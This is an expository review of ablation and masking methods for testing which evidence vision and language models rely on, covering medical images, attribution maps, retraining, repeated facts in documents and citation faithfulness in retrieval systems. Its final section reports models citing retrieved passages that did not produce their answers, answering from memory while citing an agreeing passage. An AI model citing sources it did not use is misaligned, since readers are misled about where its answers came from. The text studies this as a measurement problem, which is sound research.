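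Swapping an image for another from the same field leaves in place whatever the two have in common. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), model features that respond to written text lost 36.8% of their activity when the image was blank, but only 16.6% when another image from the same set replaced it, since that image often contained text too. Swapping similar images therefore tests whether a model uses the details of a particular image, while blanking tests whether it uses anything visual.

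Zafar and colleagues found that replacing an image with a very similar one lowered models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. This suggests that the models made little use of the details in medical images. However, the researchers chose replacement images whose own questions had different answers, and the original question could still have the same answer for the new image. For example, if both scans show a healthy heart, a model asked whether the heart is healthy should answer yes for both.

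The clearest design changes only the evidence that the question is about. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to fill in each lesion with plausible healthy tissue, then asked whether the lesion was present. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is:

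**evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"**

When a model refuses to judge an image, the researchers count its answer as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, and so does one that says "absent" whenever it detects editing. Nine commercial models had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. The models still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it, but none reported a lesion in a blank image.

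All nine models would have had a perfect score on a blank-image test. Together, the two tests show that the models needed some sort of scan to report a lesion, but often still reported one after it had been erased. They may have relied on the surrounding tissue or on traces left by the editing. Imperfect editing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they checked, and the models still reported a lesion in 43% of those. Newer models have the same problem. On a separate set of cases, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported 32% to 42% of the erased lesions.

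Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images of this kind, after which it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images. Each pair came from one patient, and only one of the two images showed a polyp. On these pairs the trained model did no better than the original model, so what it had learned from erased lesions did not carry over to images in which the polyp was naturally absent.

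## Masked images, retraining and the choice of replacement

If a model's answer changes after an experimenter removes part of the input, the result can be as ambiguous as an unchanged answer. The model may have needed the missing evidence, or it may have reacted to whatever the experimenter put in its place.

### Crosswords and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how serious this problem can be for image classifiers. They divided photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked some out, and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image). When random patches were missing from a photograph of a flatworm, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle. When the researchers blacked out half of every photograph in a large test set, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated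 categories, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. They called this distortion *missingness bias*.

A model may classify an image with a grid of blacked-out patches as a crossword, which is a reasonable guess but makes the effect of removing those patches hard to interpret. ResNet-50 changed many of its predictions even when the least prominent patches were removed first. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that removing random patches lowered its accuracy faster than removing the most relevant ones. The relevant patches tend to lie together on the object, while scattered gaps look like a maze. Judged by the drop in accuracy, random patches would therefore seem more important than the object.

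Missingness bias also affects tools that explain predictions. LIME, a popular one, switches parts of an image on and off many times and scores each part by its apparent effect. Jain and colleagues tested LIME's scores for ResNet-50 by removing the top-scoring patches. Predictions changed about as quickly when they removed random patches. The scores also depended on the colour that replaced the missing parts. Across eight colours, the top-scoring patches agreed little more than randomly chosen ones would.

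Filling the gaps with the average colour of the data set, or with random colours, caused much the same bias as black. Blurring the patches caused less, but left some of their content visible. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. Leaving patches out instead of filling them in largely removed the bias. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a similar method for convolutional networks. It kept ResNet-50's accuracy above 70% with up to half of the patches missing.

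These methods make a changed answer easier to interpret, but not an unchanged one, because the remaining patches may be enough to produce it.

### Correcting the bias at the output

Jain and colleagues also reduced the bias by training networks on images with missing patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) asked in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* whether such resource-intensive changes are necessary. In one of their examples, a model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

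They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and intact inputs:

**missingness bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on intact inputs)**

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of frequencies match. Suppose a model classifies half of a set of intact scans as "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones. The bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

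Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits. If z is the list of logits, one for each class, the corrected list is:

**R(z) = Wz + b**

MCal chooses W, a table of weights, and b, a list of constants, so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. With two classes, MCal learns only six numbers. The researchers recommend learning a separate correction for each proportion of the input removed.

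MCal was tested on eight medical data sets of images, text and patient records. It reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image set and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one set of records. It often did better than retraining the model, though not on brain scans.

They conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output. Suppose a model's tumour logit minus its healthy logit is +3 for scans with tumours and −3 for the others, and masking lowers both differences by 4. They are now −1 and −7, so the model classifies every scan as healthy. But its outputs still separate the two groups, and adding 4 restores the right answers. If masking had stopped the model from distinguishing the groups, no correction at the output could restore those answers.

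The fall in measured bias does not establish this, because the measure compares only totals. If masking changes ten answers from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten others the other way, the measured bias is zero. Accuracy on masked inputs is a better test. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved it, but they also describe accuracy with and without MCal as comparable, so the gains were probably modest. Their image tests used a vision transformer, whereas the worst problems in 2022 were in convolutional networks. The crossword predictions may therefore have a deeper cause. They would also be harder to correct with MCal, since a classifier with 1,000 categories needs about a million numbers in W and b.

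MCal learns to reproduce the original answer from a masked input, even when the mask covers the evidence for that answer. In an ablation study, this could make some necessary evidence look unnecessary.

### Removing and retraining

Another approach is to make masked images normal for the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It tests methods that claim to identify the important pixels in an image:

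1. Train a model on the original images, and use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat the process with other shares and several training runs.

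A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. The new model has seen the replacement colour throughout training and has had the chance to learn to ignore it. The gaps are no longer unusual, so if the model still does badly, the remaining pixels probably contain too little information.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, which cut the original model's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. New models trained on such images reached 63.5%, recovering about 83% of the loss. Three popular methods for ranking pixels by importance seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining (the ROAR test), they did no better than a random ranking.

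The main drawback of retraining is that the retrained model is not the one under study. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the original model used the missing pixels. This is reasonable, because a similar model could not match the original's accuracy without them. A conclusion is much harder to draw when accuracy does not fall. If two memos give the same budget, a model retrained without memo A can learn to use memo B, even if the original always used A.

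Chest X-rays show how much information can remain after part of an image is removed. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked a rectangle around the lungs and trained new models on the rest of the image. These models had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60. The remaining information could include both medically relevant signs and spurious clues such as text near the border.

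The models trained on full X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. This suggests that they used the surroundings, but the lungs-only images may also have differed more from the training images. Scores improved considerably when the researchers kept a rectangle around the lungs instead of cutting along the outline. The result was clearer for eye photographs used to diagnose glaucoma. Models retrained on photographs without the optic disc, the part doctors examine, scored 0.58, or 0.44 when the mask was a rectangle. Models trained on the disc alone scored 0.78. Most of the usable information therefore seems to be in the disc.

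### Information in the shape of a mask

The mask can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good ranking method will choose the object's pixels for removal, but a retrained model can then answer by finding the gap they leave. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the method a bad score even though it chose the right pixels.

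This happens with real images too. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs using only the masks, with no pixels from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They hid the gaps by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They then ranked eight methods with and without retraining. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. With a fixed colour, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09, so retraining matters less when the replacement is hard to detect.

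A replacement can also be too realistic. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if an experimenter masks a dog's snout and uses an image generator to fill the gap, the generator may draw another snout, which leaves the evidence in the image.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, identified another problem with the shape of the mask. They removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single randomly placed rectangle. Retrained models reached 62.0% accuracy with scattered pixels missing but only 5.3% with the rectangle missing, although neither mask used any information about the model. The rectangle did more harm because neighbouring pixels are similar, so when the removed pixels are scattered, the remaining ones preserve much more of the picture.

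As a result, a ranking method can improve its ROAR score by choosing pixels that lie close together. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the model, yet when Song and colleagues blurred the maps, the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Rong and colleagues' method had the same weakness, and blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Replacing a heart chamber in ultrasound videos

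*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested models without retraining them and used a less conspicuous replacement. The models, a convolutional network called R(2+1)D and a transformer called VideoMAE, estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

Researchers often check such models with attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the prediction. They measure how much of the highlighted area falls inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle. On adult patients, this overlap was 4.20 times the chance level for R(2+1)D and 3.55 times for VideoMAE. Both models therefore seem to rely on the ventricle, and to a similar degree.

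To test this, Han and Kim divided the video frames into a grid of 49 cells. They filled the cells covering the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, because a black hole would have been a signal in its own right. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of cells outside the ventricle. Their measure of the model's dependence on the ventricle is:

**u = |estimate without ventricle − original estimate| − |estimate without control region − original estimate|**

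Suppose the original estimate is 60%, and it becomes 48% without the ventricle and 58% without the control region. Then u is 12 − 2, or 10 percentage points, and replacing the ventricle has six times the effect of the control. The actual results were:

| | R(2+1)D, adults | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 4.20 | 3.55 | 4.71 |
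| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 13% | 62% | 17% |
| AUROC of overlap for identifying cases that depend on the ventricle | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The two models differ much more in their dependence on the ventricle than in their overlap. For VideoMAE, a video's overlap barely predicted whether the model depended on the ventricle in that video.

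Han and Kim also replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle, to test whether VideoMAE used some other region that the attribution map had correctly highlighted. The estimate depended on these cells but not on the ventricle in only 3.3% of cases for VideoMAE and 4.8% for R(2+1)D. Han and Kim then repeated the ablations with new random pixels and control regions. The reliability of the measurements was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean no random noise. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but repeating the ablations can't detect an error that affects every run in the same way.

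The result for VideoMAE depended heavily on how many frames Han and Kim changed. The expert had traced the ventricle in two frames of each video. Replacing it in only those two changed the estimate no more than the control did (0.0173 against 0.0182), apparently because the model could use the other 30 frames. The effect appeared only when they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames.

Even the full ablation leaves some relevant evidence in place. Han and Kim acknowledge that a model that got the same information from the surrounding heart muscle would count as not using the ventricle. This is realistic because the muscle moves as the chamber fills and empties. The 62% of cases in which neither region mattered are therefore not evidence that VideoMAE ignored the heart.

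The control regions also differ from the ventricle in ways that may exaggerate its importance. Han and Kim chose the control cells at random, so these cells could be scattered, whereas the cells covering the ventricle form a block. They also excluded cells that the attribution map had highlighted. Both choices could make masking the control cells less harmful. The ventricle usually looks dark on ultrasound because it contains blood, so filling it with pixels from outside may have changed its brightness as well as its structure, although Han and Kim intended to preserve brightness. The comparison between the two models is safer than the ratios, because both models were tested in nearly the same way.

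### Damage to a shared normalisation step

A removal can also disturb parts of the computation that the experimenter did not mean to touch. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found an example in a component ablation. The networks labelled each position along a stretch of DNA, and some of their blocks collected information from distant positions. Tian measured how much accuracy these blocks contributed, either by removing them from a trained network or by training a new network without them:

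| | Accuracy lost by removing the blocks | Accuracy lost by training without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated DNA | 35.1 points | 4.2 points | 8.3 |
| Real human DNA | 29.2 points | 1.8 points | 16.1 |

The explanation involves normalisation, which rescales a network's signals using their average and spread. These networks calculated both over the whole sequence, so every position received a summary of all the others. Each long-range block contained its own normalisation layers, so removing the blocks from a trained network also removed part of this summary. A new network trained without them could learn to get the summary from the remaining layers.

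Tian confirmed this by changing only the normalisation. When the normalisation did not combine positions during testing, removing the blocks after training lowered accuracy 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as training without them did. When it did combine them, the ratio was 9.1 to 9.8. The ordinary differences between a damaged network and a retrained one can explain the smaller ratios, but not the larger ones.

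Both ways of measuring the loss are accurate. The trained network needed the blocks, and a new network could perform almost as well without them. But the ablation does not show that the trained network needed the blocks because of their long reach.

Masking an input could cause a similar problem, though Tian did not test this. Suppose a layer receives the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 from four parts of an input and subtracts their average, which is 5. The third value becomes +1. If a mask changes the last value to 0, the average falls to 3 and the third value becomes +3, although that part of the input is unchanged. The model's answer might then change because the average shifted, even if the model did not need the masked content. Many networks avoid this problem by using fixed averages after training. Of 13 published models whose code Tian examined, only two calculated averages across the whole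 input during use.

### Controls for a changed answer

The simplest control is to mask a region of the same size elsewhere in the input. Song and colleagues' rectangles show that this region should also have the same shape as the target. It should contain no evidence about the question, or masking it will make the target look less important than it is. In a heart scan, for example, the muscle around the ventricle would be a poor control.

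It also helps to try several replacements, because each has its own weakness. Suppose an experimenter masks either a lesion or a control region in a set of scans, and the model's answers change at these rates (the numbers are invented):

| Replacement | Lesion masked | Control region masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | 14% | 3% | 11 points |
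| Tissue from another patient | 16% | 4% | 12 points |

Most of the black mask's effect, which seems the strongest of the three, also occurs when the lesion is still visible. The difference between hiding the lesion and leaving it visible is similar for all three replacements, which is better evidence that the lesion itself mattered. If only the black mask had produced a difference, the experimenter would have had reason to suspect that the model was reacting to the mask.

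Masking a single control region might happen to have an unusually small effect, so the experimenter should measure how large an effect chance can produce. One way is to mask 99 randomly placed regions with the target's size and shape. If only four of them have at least as large an effect as the target, the target is among the top five of 100 regions. An arbitrary region would rank that high about 5% of the time.

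It is better to measure chance overlap than to assume it, because it can differ between groups. Han and Kim estimated it by scoring random maps in the same way as the real ones, and got 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles cover less of the grid. An overlap of 0.20 would therefore be 1.2 times chance for an adult but 1.6 times chance for a child.

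## Documents that state the same fact more than once

MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDF files, includes a question about the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The highest figure in the document is 92%. The benchmark's official evidence is a chart on page 7, but the text on that page also gives the figure, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model can therefore answer correctly after an experimenter covers the official chart. Better masks and control regions don't help here, because the evidence is still in the document.

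### How common copies are

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan and colleagues counted copies of facts in two benchmarks. They split each question into the facts needed to answer it. For example, a question about a ratio needs a numerator and a denominator. They then looked for *strict copies*, which are passages, tables or charts outside the official evidence that by themselves give the same value for the same thing. "About a third" is only a loose copy of 33%, and a pointer such as "see page 16" is not a copy.

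Claude, a language model, did the annotation by following a written protocol. Two people then checked 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had found strict copies for 30 of them. The reviewers confirmed strict copies for 28 of those and judged the copies for the other two to be loose. Both reviewers also found copies for four of the other 30 questions, where Claude had found none, so Claude's counts are probably too low.

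By Claude's count, 19.5% of the test questions from MMLongBench-Doc had a strict copy of a needed fact outside the official evidence. In MMDocRAG, which gives a model 15 candidate passages and images per question, the figure was 28%. The researchers used the human review to estimate the true rates:

**corrected rate = r × c + (1 − r) × m**

Here r is Claude's rate, c is the share of the copies it reported that the reviewers confirmed, and m is the share of supposedly copy-free questions for which the reviewers found a copy. This gives 0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 2/15, or about 30%, for MMLongBench-Doc and about 34% for MMDocRAG. Both estimates are rough because m comes from only 15 questions per benchmark.

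The rate varies a lot by type of document. With an earlier pilot sample included, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had copies, compared with one of 24 about tutorial slides. In about half of the MMLongBench-Doc test questions that had copies, the original and a copy were split between text and visual material, typically with a sentence restating a value from a chart.

### Masking one copy and masking them all

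For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues used 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts that seemed to appear only in the official region. They gave each model six pages, always including any page with a known copy, and covered the relevant lines with grey boxes. One of the four models read only text, so it saw a placeholder instead. The percentages below cover only the questions that each model answered correctly with nothing masked:

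| Model | Still right with the official region masked | Still right with every known statement masked | Right after the single mask, wrong after the full one | Control facts: still right with the official region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 11.4% |

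Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, correctly answered 29 of the questions whose answers were stated more than once in the document. It still got 25 right when the researchers masked the official region, but only nine when they masked every known statement of the fact. So 16 of the 29 answers (55%) depended on the fact but did not need the official region. An experimenter who masked only the official region would have been wrong to conclude that these 16 answers did not depend on the document.

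The masks usually work on the control facts, which have no known copy. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone does not explain the results either.

The prompt told models to reply "Not answerable" if the document did not contain the answer. A model that had memorized an answer could therefore still reply "Not answerable" once the document no longer stated it, which would look like dependence on the document. This is unlikely to explain the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rarely gave that reply on the masked control questions. On the 16 questions, it gave wrong answers, such as 72 instead of 92.

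The researchers also masked the copies while leaving the official region visible. The text-only model answered 19 of 25 questions correctly with the official region masked, 19 with the copies masked, and 5 with both masked. This is the same pattern as in the two-memo example.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from 25 to 32 questions per model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 95% interval around 55% runs from 37% to 75%. The researchers also chose inputs that contained a copy, so the figures do not estimate how often masking a single location gives a misleading result in documents generally.

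### Answers that survive both masks

Between 20% and 53% of the correct answers stayed correct even under the full mask. Yuan and colleagues read these answers and found explanations other than memory. Of the nine from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most stayed correct because the value was still visible in a logo, chart or picture, or because a long title appeared elsewhere. In one case, the scoring program treated 6.31 and 6.29 as the same answer.

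They also examined the control questions that two models still answered correctly with the official region masked. They left out questions that the model could answer without the document:

| Why the answer survived | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Another passage or figure label stated the fact | 3 | 6 |
| A picture showed it | 3 | 5 |
| The model could count or infer it from what remained | 2 | 3 |
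| The model guessed among a few options | 3 | 0 |
| The model remembered the published source | 0 | 5 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the evidence was still in the input in 14 of the 19 cases. In the other five, the model answered from memory, even though it had failed the same questions when it saw no document. Perhaps the remaining pages helped it recognise the source. If so, testing a model without the document can underestimate what it remembers of that document.

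Missed copies make the effect in the main experiment look smaller than it is, because an answer that uses a missed copy will survive both masks. The share of answers that survived only the single mask (41–56%) may therefore be an underestimate for these questions.

### Finding the copies automatically

An experimenter who doesn't know where the copies are could try removing passages in different combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A document with 36 passages has 630 pairs and about 69 billion possible subsets. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise when looking for sets of model components. It removes whatever has the largest effect, then repeats with what is left. But if two passages are perfect substitutes, removing either has no effect, so the search has no basis for removing either one first.

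Yuan and colleagues instead searched for passages with the same meaning. A vision-language model looked at the official region and wrote down the fact it supplied, along with its key numbers and phrases. A search then collected passages that contained those phrases or seemed relevant. The same model checked whether each passage established the fact by itself, and the researchers masked every passage it accepted. They compared the result with masking the annotated copies:

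**share of gap closed = (survival with one region masked − survival with detected copies masked) / (survival with one region masked − survival with annotated copies masked)**

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this is (86.2 − 37.9) / (86.2 − 24.1), or 78%. The 24.1% is lower than the 31.0% in the earlier table because these masks covered whole blocks of text instead of single lines. The method closed about the same share of the gap for InternVL3-8B and the text-only model. Masking an equal area of unrelated text had little effect.

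The detector could do well despite finding only about half of the pages with copies, because masking requires only the copies in the six pages shown to the model. A simpler rule, which masked every block containing a key phrase, removed even more correct answers. But it masked three times the area and changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the control questions, compared with 3.3% for the detector. The simpler rule can mask unrelated text because a figure such as "41%" can appear many times with different meanings.

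### How attribution methods divide the credit

Attribution methods that remove passages at random face the same problem. ContextCite, for example, keeps each passage with probability ½, repeats this many times, and fits a linear model that gives every passage a score. Suppose that n passages state a fact and the model answers correctly whenever at least one of them is present. With a given copy present, the model is always right. Without it, the model fails only if the other n − 1 copies are also missing. The average difference that one copy makes is therefore:

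**score of one copy = (½)ⁿ⁻¹**

When a document states a fact only once, that statement scores 1. With two copies, each scores ½, and with four, each scores ⅛. The four scores add up to only ½, whereas Shapley values would give each copy ¼, for a total of 1.

Yuan and colleagues tested ContextCite on the text-only model. When a fact had copies, the official passage scored about a third as high as it did for control facts, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as high as the single passage did for a control fact. The ranks of individual passages were not very stable, so these averages are more reliable than the result for any one question.

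*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the Shapley value to measure how much each document contributes to a summary. Dividing credit this way is sensible for rewarding the owners of two identical documents, but it does not help an auditor find out which one the model used.

A benchmark built by removing passages can also hide the problem. DocAttriBench labels as correct evidence the part of a page whose removal most reduces a model's confidence in the answer, and it discards ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated from the same source, the benchmark kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies. They did not have its filtering records, so they could not confirm that the copies were the reason. Whatever the cause, a method that fails on repeated facts will tend to look better on this benchmark than on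 the original questions.

*Jevidence* shows how much the choice of questions can matter. It ranks passages by leave-one-out and by a method that predicts leave-one-out scores from a model's attention to each passage, then checks how often the top-ranked passage is one that people marked as evidence. On questions where removing a single marked passage clearly lowered the answer's probability, the attention method was ahead by only 1.2 points for one model and 4.6 for another. It was ahead by 20 to 30 points and 34 to 42 points on the remaining questions, where only removing all the marked passages mattered, unmarked text also contained the evidence, or the model did not need the document.

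A method trained on leave-one-out scores can outperform them, probably because it learns what attention to evidence looks like on questions where leave-one-out works, then detects the same pattern on questions where it doesn't. But the test measures agreement with what people marked as evidence. People would mark both of two identical memos, so ranking either one first would count as a success, whichever one the model had used.

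### Scores that ignore repetition

Another approach is to give no credit for repetition. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, proposed a method called RISE, which starts from the information an item adds to everything else in the input:

**unique contribution of item i = I(item i; output | all other items)**

RISE measures an item's contribution as the information it gives about the output to someone who already knows the other items, then divides each contribution by the total so that the scores are comparable. Suppose that memos A and B always state the same budget, which is 40 in half of a large set of inputs and 50 in the other half. The budget carries one bit of information, but anyone who has seen one memo learns nothing more from the other, so both contributions are zero.

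Sengupta and colleagues prove that exact duplicates always score zero. This is correct if the score measures unique information, but it conflicts with their motivating example, in which two people tell a traveller to turn left and a third says to turn right. They write that a good explanation should mainly credit the first person who said "left" and give the one who repeated it almost nothing, but their formula gives both of them zero.

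The result about duplicates also contradicts their claim that adding a redundant item leaves the scores of the original items unchanged. Memo A receives all the credit when it is the only item, but its score falls to zero when we add an identical memo B.

In one test on the small language model GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures. Both methods divided credit among overlapping passages less than attention scores did. Neither method can identify a repeated passage that the model used.

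Sengupta and colleagues also describe a version of RISE that scores a group of items together. If the two memos form a group, their joint contribution is correctly scored as one bit. This version is the counterpart of joint ablation, and it also requires the experimenter to know which items belong together. Sengupta and colleagues present RISE as a way to find the parts of the context that are "truly used", but they do not claim that it identifies the causal pathway inside a model.

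### The but-for test

Removing one passage and checking whether the answer changes is like asking, as lawyers often do, whether a harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. Philosophers have long known that this kind of test fails when more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. This is called overdetermination, and by the but-for test, neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire.

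In the earlier example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Most people say that Suzy broke it, but the test again finds no cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered a solution in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001. Their definition applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. If we suppose that Billy didn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw passes. But Billy's throw also passes if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw, so Halpern and Pearl needed further conditions to exclude it. Later counterexamples led to revisions of the definition.

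Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler rule. When we test a possible cause, we may hold other facts fixed, but only as they actually were. An event, or a combination of events, is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If we change the event while holding some set of other facts as they actually were, the outcome doesn't happen.
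3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never keeps the bottle whole, whatever else we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it. In the forest, only removing both the lightning and the match prevents the fire. The cause is therefore the two together, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause". *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that the earlier version of the definition counted each as a cause by itself.

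### Why joint ablation does not identify the copy

Suppose we apply Halpern's definition to the two memos that both give a budget of 40, and consider only whether each memo is present and what the model answers. The cause is then the two memos together, as joint ablation shows. This is true both for model P, which reads memo A first, and for model Q, which reads memo B first.

We can also include which memo each model reads. P does not read memo B on the original input. If we hold that fixed and delete memo A, P has no figure to report, so memo A is a cause of its answer. Deleting memo B doesn't change P's answer, because P still reads memo A. For Q, the results are reversed. The definition now distinguishes the models correctly, but only because we described how each one works.

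An experimenter cannot run this test by deleting passages. They would have to delete memo A while stopping P from reading memo B instead, with B still in the input. Deleting B as well would stop P from reading it, but would also change whether B was present, which Halpern's rule does not allow. To hold fixed what P reads, the experimenter has to intervene inside the model.

Such definitions generally require choosing the right facts. *Graded Causation and Defaults* notes that one event may cause another in one causal model but not in a different one. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's definition to neural network predictions, which can identify the sets of inputs a prediction depends on. But if the analysis includes only the memos and the answer, P and Q will still look the same.

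Real documents that repeat a fact may also be less interchangeable than the memos. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked language models about invented events, so that the models could not answer from memory. Without documents, the models were right at most 3% of the time. Several identical copies of a document did not improve their accuracy significantly more than one copy did. But giving them documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17% to 47%, although a stronger model could find the answer in each document alone.

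This suggests that models can benefit from reading the same fact in several forms, perhaps because one document makes another easier to understand. If a model combines two such documents to get the answer, it is a mistake to ask which one it used, because it used both.

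## Deleting a cited passage or changing what it says

Masking every copy of a fact in a document does not remove the fact from the model's memory. This is a problem when testing whether a system that answers questions with citations relies on the passages it cites. Most such systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which they search a collection for relevant passages, put these in the prompt, and have a language model write an answer that cites them. The model can give an answer it learned in training and cite a passage that happens to agree, even though readers tend to assume that the answer came from that passage.

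In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct whether the model read the answer there or remembered it, and the output is the same in both cases. They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model cites a document to support an answer it remembered.

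Researchers tested Command R+, which its developer had trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the questions again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

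So a few matching words are often enough to get a document cited. The passages the model had originally cited were still in the prompt, and it could have read the answer in the right document and then cited the wrong one as well. The experiment therefore does not show that the answers came from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, decides whether to cite. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal states between the runs. Swapping the state at the word "Uganda" in "What is the capital of Uganda?" was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to rely heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same thing. Strengthening the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations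 and barely affected the answers. Citing and answering may therefore be partly separate processes, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers.

### Changing a value and asking again

*Cited but Unused* uses substitution to test where answers come from. The researchers gave each model 800 questions with five retrieved passages per question, and followed these steps:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
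2. Replace it throughout the passages with a false value.
3. Ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, count the answer as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, count it as coming from memory. Leave out most other cases.

For example, they changed 1977 to 1952 in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages. After another edit, the same model took an absurd date from the passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967.

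| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Other answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

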